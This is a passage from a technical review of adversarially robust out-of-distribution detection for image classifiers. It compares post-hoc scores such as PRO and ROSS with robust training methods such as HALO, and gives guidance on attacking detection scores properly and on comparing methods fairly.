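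HALO and ALOE, however, train the network to be stable on outliers. PRO therefore probably has less to exploit, although outliers whose confidence is already low would do no harm. Chen and colleagues did not test PRO on such networks. Their robust networks come mainly from a list of models that resist common corruptions, although Chen and colleagues call them adversarially trained. The main robust CIFAR-10 network, LRR, is a single checkpoint. The supplement to *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* adds three more CIFAR-10 networks. All figures in the next table are averages over the six OOD datasets, without an attacker.

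| ID data | Network | FPR95, GEN | FPR95, PRO with GEN | AUROC, GEN | AUROC, PRO with GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | standard | 41.04 | 29.60 | 90.30 | 91.79 |
| CIFAR-10 | LRR | 42.85 | 19.82 | 92.14 | 95.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | LRR-CARD-Deck | 21.42 | 23.91 | 93.67 | 94.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | Binary-CARD-Deck | 25.15 | 27.21 | 92.60 | 92.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | AugMix | 24.23 | 23.92 | 93.22 | 93.36 |
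| CIFAR-100 | standard | 55.95 | 55.66 | 80.23 | 80.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | LRR | 52.65 | 52.16 | 80.92 | 80.72 |

The large improvement on LRR isn't typical of robust networks. On the other three robust CIFAR-10 networks, PRO changed AUROC by less than half a point, and FPR95 got worse on two of them. The standard CIFAR-10 networks gained more than any robust network except LRR, so the link between PRO and robust training remains mostly a hypothesis.

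PRO also helps less when there are more classes. On CIFAR-100 it made almost no difference with GEN, and on a standard ImageNet network it slightly lowered AUROC for both near and far outliers. Chen and colleagues found that ID scores become less stable as the number of classes grows, which removes the difference that PRO relies on. The best step size and number of steps vary between networks, so both must be tuned on validation data for each network.

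### ROSS: the median and spread under noise

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, use random noise instead of a directed search. Their method, ROSS, uses median smoothing, which scores many noisy copies of the input and takes the median. A few extreme scores can't move the median far. ROSS also uses the spread of the scores, on the hypothesis that outliers' scores vary more under noise.

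1. Make $N = 25$ copies of the image and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.1$ to each.
2. Compute the base score of every copy.
3. Take the median $m$ of these scores and their median absolute deviation $d$, which is the median distance of the scores from $m$.
4. Compare $m$ with a threshold $S_{95}$, chosen so that 95% of held-out ID images have a median above it.
5. Add a bonus for stability if $m$ is above the threshold.

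The final score is

$$S_{\text{ROSS}} = \min(S_{95}, m) + \max(0, m - S_{95})\Big(1 + \frac{\lambda}{d}\Big)$$

with $\lambda = 0.05$ in the main experiments. Below the threshold this is simply $m$. Above it, the formula simplifies to $m + \lambda(m - S_{95})/d$, so a smaller spread gives a larger bonus.

Here is an example with MSP as the base score, a threshold of 0.60 and only five noisy copies of each image.

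| Input | Scores of the noisy copies | Median $m$ | Deviation $d$ | ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID image | 0.88, 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 2.46 |
| Unstable outlier | 0.62, 0.80, 0.92, 0.97, 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 1.15 |
| Stable outlier | 0.308, 0.309, 0.310, 0.311, 0.312 | 0.31 | 0.001 | 0.31 |

The medians alone rank the unstable outlier just above the ID image. The ID image gets a bonus of $0.05 \times 0.31 / 0.01 = 1.55$ and the unstable outlier only $0.05 \times 0.32 / 0.07 = 0.23$, which reverses their order. ROSS needs the threshold to handle the stable outlier. Simply dividing the median by the deviation would give that outlier 310, far above the ID image's 91, only because the network is consistently unsure about it.

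Stoica and colleagues report experiments only on standard networks. The next table gives average AUROC for standard CIFAR-10 networks. The clean figures for GEN and PRO are from Chen and colleagues, who used the same benchmark.

| Score | Clean | ID→OOD, 4/255 | OOD→ID, 4/255 | ID→OOD, 8/255 | OOD→ID, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN | 90.30 | 52.36 | 24.07 | 26.04 | 3.51 |
| PRO with GEN | 91.79 | 71.85 | 41.28 | 55.99 | 10.54 |
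| ROSS with GEN, $\sigma = 0.025$ | 91.15 | 65.98 | 55.65 | 44.82 | 18.94 |
| ROSS with GEN, $\sigma = 0.05$ | 89.55 | 71.11 | 66.65 | 54.90 | 43.85 |
| ROSS with GEN, $\sigma = 0.1$ | 84.72 | 71.95 | 71.62 | 56.85 | 54.32 |
| ROSS with GEN, $\sigma = 0.25$ | 58.84 | 57.41 | 57.21 | 55.80 | 50.46 |

PRO defends mainly against ID→OOD attacks. After such an attack, the ID image already has a low score and a further search lowers it only a little, while the scores of unaltered outliers still fall. An OOD→ID attack with a large budget can move an outlier so far that PRO's tiny search doesn't return it to a low score. Under OOD→ID attacks on CIFAR-100 with a budget of 4/255, PRO even lowered the AUROC of fDBD, a score based on distances to the decision boundaries, from 30.40% to 28.38%.

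At $\sigma = 0.1$, ROSS performs about equally well against ID→OOD and OOD→ID attacks. Stoica and colleagues attribute this symmetry to random noise having no preferred direction, but it also depends on the amount of noise. With $\sigma = 0.025$ and a budget of 8/255, AUROC is 44.82% under ID→OOD attacks and 18.94% under OOD→ID attacks.

More noise lowers clean performance because it damages the images. Raising $\sigma$ from 0.025 to 0.1 reduces clean AUROC by 6.4 points, and at 0.25 the detector performs poorly even without an attacker. Yet no setting achieves more than 57% under both attacks at 8/255, which is not far above chance.

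Geometry suggests why the noise can't undo such an attack. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, and changing each by 8/255 moves the image a distance of $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 = 1.74$. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in any one direction. If both use the pixel scale from 0 to 1, the attacker has moved the image about 17 standard deviations in the most harmful direction, and almost none of the noisy copies get back to where they would have been without the attack.

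The stability bonus is less reliable than the median. With GEN on CIFAR-10, adding the bonus to the median lowered clean FPR95 from 53.79% to 45.77%. With energy, it also lowered FPR95 but reduced AUROC from 87.49% to 84.42%. It had almost no effect on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On those datasets, the spread alone had AUROCs of 34% and 38%, so outliers tended to have more stable scores than ID images, contrary to the hypothesis. Any robustness ROSS has on such networks probably comes mostly from median smoothing.

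The drop in detection performance on clean data also varies. On CIFAR-100, ROSS had an AUROC of 69.83%, about ten points below the figure Chen and colleagues report for plain GEN. On ImageNet, the difference was about half a point.

### What a better score costs and what it can't replace

PRO with five steps evaluates the network six times and computes five gradients, and its steps must run one after another. ROSS needs 25 evaluations but no gradients, and a graphics processor can run all of them together. Stoica and colleagues measured 11.43 milliseconds per image for ROSS and 9.6 for plain MSP. The difference is this small only when the processor has spare capacity. On a system that already fills its processor with images, ROSS would take closer to 25 times as long as MSP. Using five copies instead of 25 changed AUROC by less than one point in their tests, so five is a sensible choice for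 such a system.

Training still has a much larger effect under strong attacks. At 8/255, HALO with GEN averages 77.8% AUROC under ID→OOD attacks and 79.6% under OOD→ID attacks, compared with 56.9% and 54.3% for ROSS on a standard network, on the same six OOD datasets. HALO also has the higher clean AUROC, 91.1% against 84.7%. The two papers use different networks and slightly different attacks, but these differences are too small to explain a gap of more than 20 points. However, HALO has to train on outliers and attacked images, which the post-hoc methods avoid.

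Nobody seems to have tested whether ROSS would improve a HALO network. Robust networks may tolerate the noise better, in which case ROSS would reduce performance on clean images less. But HALO already trains the outputs for outliers to be stable, so their spread might be less informative. In their main tests, Stoica and colleagues attacked the base score rather than ROSS as a whole, a choice the next section discusses.

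### Choosing a score in practice

If the training objective is known, the first score to try is the output that was trained to recognise outliers. If training added an extra class, a discriminator or a binary layer, this is the output of that component, perhaps multiplied by the classifier's confidence. For energy-margin training, it is energy. For HALO, ALOE and other methods that train the softmax output on outliers, GEN is a good first choice, and MSP is a useful check because it has the clearest link to the stability terms. Energy is a reasonable alternative if the mean logit hardly varies. When two scores are within a point of each other, the one that performs better at the threshold the system will use is preferable. PRO is worth trying on a network with few classes that was trained with attacks on ID images only.

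If the training objective is unknown, the network's behaviour gives some clues:

1. Count the outputs. An extra class or a second network probably carries information about outliers, and the score should include it.
2. Give the network some varied outliers. Softmax outputs close to uniform suggest outlier exposure, especially if ID images get confident predictions.
3. Compare the energies and mean logits of ID images and outliers. If the energies cluster around two separate levels and the mean logits differ too, training probably included energy margins.
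4. Attack the score with a small budget. If AUROC falls almost to zero, the network probably had no robust training for detection, and a different post-hoc score is unlikely to make up for that.
5. Compare MSP, GEN, energy and KNN on clean and attacked validation data. Then test the winner on other outliers, because choosing the best of several scores makes its validation result look better than it is.

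None of these clues proves how a network was trained. For example, a network trained without outliers can also be uncertain about some outliers. The comparison in the last step should therefore count for more than a guess about the training.

If the model can't be retrained, the attacker's likely budget matters most in choosing a score. With no attacker and few classes, PRO with GEN may improve detection for a moderate amount of extra computation, but it needs access to gradients, which ROSS does not. For small attacks, ROSS should use the lowest noise level that gives enough protection. On standard CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 2/255, for example, $\sigma = 0.05$ raised AUROC from 72.01% to 80.69% under ID→OOD attacks and from 56.93% to 79.34% under OOD→ID attacks, while clean AUROC stayed within a point of plain GEN.

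Neither method is good enough for a budget of 8/255. Even the best version of ROSS, with fDBD as its base score, had an AUROC of only about 59% under either attack. Training a new discriminator on the frozen features doesn't solve the problem either, since ATD lost nearly all its robustness when its features came from an ordinary classifier. The remaining option is to leave the classifier as it is and train a second, robust network that takes the original images as input and is used only for detection.

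## Testing the detector with attacks on the score it uses

A robustness test has to attack the score that the detector uses. Otherwise a weak attack can make a fragile detector look robust. This happened with OSAD, a robust training method that adds denoising layers to a classifier and detects outliers with OpenMax. Its developers had tested it only with attacks on the classifier's label. Azizmalayeri and colleagues compared such an attack with one on the detector, altering CIFAR-10 images by up to 8/255. The attack on the label cut OSAD's classification accuracy to 41.9% but lowered its detection AUROC only from 82.7% to 81.3%. The attack on the detector left accuracy at 77.7% and lowered AUROC to 54.4%, close to chance.

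Some attackers want the classifier to mislabel an image and the detector to accept it. *TriScore* (2026) describes a post-hoc detector that uses energy among other signals. The paper measures how often an attack achieves both goals when the threshold rejects 5% of ID images. A weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the attack targets the detector as well as the classifier. On the Swin-T transformer, the success rate was 16.3% with $\lambda = 0$, which attacks only the classifier. It rose to 99.3% with $\lambda = 0.5$ and fell to 21.6% with $\lambda = 4$. A tester who tried only the smallest or the largest weight would have thought the detector fairly robust. *TriScore* concludes that its detector is not robust to this attack.

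### Choosing what to attack

PGD perturbs an image to increase a quantity $J$. In this section a higher score $s(x)$ means "more OOD", so the natural choice is $J = s(x)$ for an ID image and $J = -s(x)$ for an outlier. Testers often use a closely related quantity instead. The first three rows below list the quantities that Lyons Keenan and colleagues used, and the last two apply the same rule to other scores.

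| Detector uses | ID→OOD attack increases | OOD→ID attack increases |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax output | $-\mathrm{CE}(p, \mathcal U)$ | $\mathrm{CE}(p, \mathcal U)$ |
| Extra class | $\log p_{K+1}$ | $-\log p_{K+1}$ |
| Discriminator ($D = 1$ means ID) | $-\log D(z)$ | $-\log(1 - D(z))$ |
| Energy | $E(x)$ | $-E(x)$ |
| Mahalanobis distance | $\min_c d_c(z)$ | $-\min_c d_c(z)$ |

Lyons Keenan and colleagues consider the softmax attack effective for MSP, GEN and ODIN, but its objective isn't quite the right one for MSP. The following calculation, which is not from their paper, shows the difference.

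Suppose a ten-class network gives an ID image probabilities of 0.80 for the top class, 0.18 for the runner-up and 0.0025 for each of the other eight. The derivative of $\mathrm{CE}(p, \mathcal U)$ with respect to the logit $f_c$ is $p_c - 1/K$. An attack can therefore reduce this cross-entropy by lowering the runner-up's logit, because 0.18 is above 0.1, and by raising the other eight. But raising the runner-up's logit lowers the confidence. The derivative of $\log \max_c p_c$ with respect to the logit of any class other than the top one is $-p_c$, so raising the runner-up's logit has 72 times as much effect as raising one of the eight by the same small amount.

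Attacking the confidence directly can also fail when the confidence is extremely close to 1, because its gradient is then so small that rounding errors can distort or erase it. The cross-entropy to uniform still has a large gradient in that case. It is safest to run both attacks and keep the more damaging result for each image.

### Why feature distances need their own attack

Lyons Keenan and colleagues warn that the softmax attack is less reliable for feature distances such as RMDS. They did not attack RMDS directly because the softmax attack had already lowered its AUROC considerably. This drop shows that RMDS is vulnerable, but it is not enough to compare RMDS with other scores.

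The warning applies to RMDS in the comparison of seven scores on one HALO network and, by the same reasoning, to SHE. The OpenMax figures may also be somewhat high, since OpenMax adds an estimate that the attack doesn't target. If the mean logit hardly varies, energy is less of a concern because it is then effectively a softmax score.

The two-sided attack in that comparison lowered AUROC less with RMDS (23.6 points) than with MSP (28.1 points). Azizmalayeri and colleagues got the opposite result when they attacked each score directly. The table shows their AUROC percentages for five robust CIFAR-10 networks.

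| Training | MSP, clean | MSP, two-sided | RMDS, clean | RMDS, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 73.5 | 17.4 | 83.6 | 15.1 |
| HAT | 77.0 | 32.5 | 87.8 | 25.8 |
| OSAD | 69.8 | 15.4 | 77.6 | 12.3 |
| ALOE with clean outliers | 78.0 | 28.5 | 78.0 | 7.5 |
| ALOE | 84.3 | 28.7 | 81.5 | 2.2 |

RMDS lost 11 to 24 points more than MSP on every network. None of these is a HALO network, so the missing figure can't be taken from these results, but the 59.61% that HALO reached with RMDS under a two-sided attack is probably much too high.

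### Running the test

1. Choose the score, its settings and the threshold on clean validation data, and keep them fixed.
2. Attack only the ID images, then only the outliers, then both. Attacking only the outliers would have hidden ATOM's main weakness.
3. Increase the number of attack steps until the results settle, and try several random starting points.
4. Add attacks that do not use the detector's gradients.
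5. If the detector adds noise to its input or searches around it, attack that whole procedure as well as the underlying score.
6. Report clean and attacked results together, for the same network and score, with the attack's budget, target and number of steps.

The fixed threshold matters because FPR95 is normally computed with a new threshold for each dataset. Suppose a detector accepts images scoring below 0.4, which includes 95% of clean ID images, and an attack raises most of their scores to 0.6. The deployed detector would reject these images. Computing FPR95 on the attacked data instead raises the threshold until 95% of them are accepted, then counts how many outliers are accepted too. The result can still show that the detector has failed, but it reports the failure as accepted outliers rather than rejected ID images. Testers should also report how many attacked ID images are rejected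 and how many attacked outliers are accepted at the original threshold.

For step 3, Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured HALO's average AUROC, in per cent, with different numbers of PGD steps.

| Steps | ID→OOD attack | OOD→ID attack | Two-sided attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78.35 | 80.15 | 63.06 |
| 10 | 77.96 | 79.78 | 62.23 |
| 20 | 77.83 | 79.65 | 61.94 |
| 40 | 77.78 | 79.59 | 61.81 |
| 80 | 77.76 | 79.57 | 61.76 |
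| 120 | 77.75 | 79.56 | 61.75 |

Increasing the number of steps from 5 to 40 lowered the two-sided AUROC by 1.25 points, and increasing it from 40 to 120 lowered it by only 0.06, so 40 steps are enough here. The step size decreased as the number of steps grew, so that every attack could change a pixel by up to 2.5 times the budget in total before PGD projected the change back to within the budget.

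When more steps of one attack no longer lower a detector's AUROC, a different attack still might. *RODEO* (2025), a paper on training outlier detectors with generated outliers, tests a detector that treats one CIFAR-10 class as normal and the others as outliers. Its average AUROC was 87.4% on clean images, 70.2% under PGD with 1,000 steps and 69.3% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. It was 85.6% under an attack without access to the gradients, so testing with only that attack would have made the detector look almost unaffected.

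### What black-box attacks can reveal

PGD is a white-box attack, meaning it uses the network's internal values and gradients, which a black-box attack does not. In a transferred attack, the tester creates perturbations for one network and applies them to another. Square Attack makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help the attack. Lyons Keenan and colleagues adapted it to keep changes that move the entropy in the desired direction, and ran it for 1,000 iterations.

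They tried both kinds of attack on HALO with MSP as the score, CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data. Clean AUROC was 85.71%.

| Attack | ID→OOD | OOD→ID | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on HALO itself | 65.97 | 67.93 | 45.48 |
| Transferred from ATD | 78.28 | 78.34 | 69.15 |
| Square Attack | 77.41 | 78.39 | 68.56 |

HALO passes this check because both black-box attacks were much weaker than PGD. An attacker with full access can use any perturbation that a black-box attack finds, so the best white-box attack must do at least as much damage. If a black-box attack does more damage than PGD, then PGD has not found the strongest perturbations. For example, if Square Attack had lowered the two-sided AUROC to 40%, the 45.48% from PGD would have overstated HALO's robustness.

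When PGD misses harmful perturbations, the usual cause is gradient masking, where the gradients are zero or misleading. For example, a detector that rounds its score to two decimal places has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, can still find harmful perturbations, so the rounding hasn't made the detector any safer. The tester should attack the unrounded score instead.

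A black-box attack that does little damage is not enough to show that a detector is robust, because the attack may be a poor one. Azizmalayeri and colleagues transferred one-step attacks to ATD from seven other detectors. Two-sided AUROC ranged from 86.5% to 92.8%, compared with 69.3% under PGD on ATD itself. The most damaging perturbations came from a HAT classifier, the same kind of network that supplies ATD's features. A similar network, such as one trained by the same method with a different random seed, is therefore probably a good source for a transferred attack.

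### Two weaker kinds of evidence

The one-step attack that Botschen and colleagues used to test adversarial outlier exposure doesn't target the energy score, and it also seems too weak. Their networks stayed above chance at every budget up to 1.0, which is suspiciously good. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, an attacker with a budget of 1.0 could replace any outlier with a real ID image, and no detector could do better than chance. If they first normalised the images in the standard way, a budget of 1.0 was still around 60/255 on the original pixel scale, several times the usual 8/255.

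With budgets this large, a single step is likely to overshoot the most harmful changes, so the advantage over ordinary outlier exposure could shrink or vanish under a multi-step attack. Testing with a very large budget is therefore a useful check on the attack. AUROC should fall to chance or below, and if it doesn't, the attack needs improvement.

The detector ROSS takes the median score of many noisy copies of an image. In their standard evaluation, Stoica and colleagues ran 40 steps of PGD on the base score, such as GEN, and then gave the altered image to ROSS. They argue that the base score provides the most precise gradient, and that shifting the base score far enough also shifts the median.

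They also tried an adaptive attack, which is one designed for this defence. It used expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over random versions of the input, here the noisy copies. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, five copies and a budget of 4/255, this attack was weaker than the standard one, with AUROC about 3% higher and FPR95 about 7% lower. They report that black-box attacks could not reliably degrade ROSS within 8/255, but give no figures.

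The attack on the base score did the most damage of those tried, which supports using it as the main test, but these results don't show that it is close to the worst case. An attacker who can target the whole procedure can also target the base score, so the best adaptive attack must be at least as strong as the standard one. EOT was weaker, so it was a poor adaptive attack. Stoica and colleagues point to the high variance of its gradient estimates, which averaging over far more than five copies at each step would reduce. Another option is to attack the average base score over the noisy copies, which is smoother than their median. Until someone tries such attacks, the published AUROCs for ROSS are best read as upper limits on its robustness.

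### Levels of robustness testing

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 post-hoc detectors on a different task. They altered ID images so that the classifier mislabelled them, then measured whether the detectors flagged the altered images as OOD. The table gives AUROC percentages for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, under attacks with a budget of 4/255.

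| Score | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 70.45 | 4.08 |
| GEN | 73.28 | 0.21 |
| Energy | 74.42 | 0.12 |
| RMDS | 73.33 | 95.23 |
| Mahalanobis | 52.93 | 99.95 |

MSP, GEN and energy look moderately useful under the one-step attack. PGD almost completely reverses their rankings, presumably because it makes the network more confident in the wrong label than it usually is in the right one.

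The Mahalanobis scores seem to succeed against PGD, but the attack was not designed to keep the feature distances normal. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the Mahalanobis score directly on a transformer trained on CIFAR-10, altering only the ID images, AUROC fell from 99.5% to 13.6%. They used a different task and network, but their result is a strong reason not to treat the 99.95% as evidence of robust detection.

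Lorenz and colleagues propose four levels of testing:

1. Use strong attacks with settings that don't weaken them. They advise against one-step attacks.
2. Go beyond a small network trained on CIFAR-10, preferably to ImageNet.
3. Develop a countermeasure to the attack, and expect attackers to look for a way around it. They can, for instance, approximate the gradient of a step that has none.
4. Test against adaptive attacks, or against outliers altered to look ID.

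They want every new detector to pass at least level 1, and do not consider resistance to adaptive attacks the ultimate goal of OOD detection. That is reasonable for a detector meant only for natural changes in the data. The order is misleading for a detector whose developers claim robustness, because a level 1 test may never attack the detection score, so such a detector needs the level 4 attacks from the start.

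Level 2 can also change the conclusions. In the ablation study by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, HALO had a two-sided AUROC of 60.41% and TRADES 46.26% when CIFAR-10 was the ID data. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, HALO had 30.05% and TRADES 30.04%, both far worse than chance. HALO's two-sided advantage had disappeared, although it was still ahead on clean images and under attacks on one side only.

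### Comparing methods fairly

Whether ALOE appears more robust than standard adversarial training depends on the detection score. In the table of five networks above, ALOE leads by 11.3 points with MSP under a two-sided attack and trails by 12.9 points with RMDS. Both results are correct for their combination of network and score, but the RMDS result is a poor guide to how ALOE performs when used as intended.

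Using a single score for every method can put some of them at a disadvantage. In their main comparison, Lyons Keenan and colleagues used GEN for OSAD, although OSAD comes with OpenMax. Azizmalayeri and colleagues did not test GEN, but they found that OSAD's clean AUROC was 82.7% with OpenMax and only 69.8% with MSP, so the choice of score can matter a great deal. But if every method uses its own score, readers can't tell how much of a difference between methods comes from the training. A good comparison therefore includes results with a shared score and with each method's own score.

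The training data can matter just as much. ATD's developers used a feature network trained with extra images, but Lyons Keenan and colleagues left those images out of their main comparison. HALO's two-sided lead over ATD, averaged over the six OOD datasets, was 12.9 points without the extra images and 1.7 points when both methods had them. The second lead is small partly because ATD does exceptionally well on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Without MNIST, the lead with the extra images is 7.3 points.

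The following checklist covers these problems:

- Test each method with its native score, the one its developers designed it to use.
- Test the methods with a common score as well, wherever their outputs allow it. A classifier with $K$ outputs can use MSP or GEN, but a discriminator can't.
- Attack every combination of network and score with a target suited to that score. The same attack on all of them is not a fair test if it suits only some.
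- Give every attack the same budget, and enough steps for its results to settle. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used 100 steps against their own method and 10 against the others, which is generous to the competitors but may overstate their robustness.
- Use the same ID training data, auxiliary outliers and network size, or report separately what the extra resources add.
- Choose all settings on validation outliers that are not in the final test.
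- Report clean, ID→OOD, OOD→ID and two-sided results for each OOD dataset as well as the average, and repeat the training with several random seeds.
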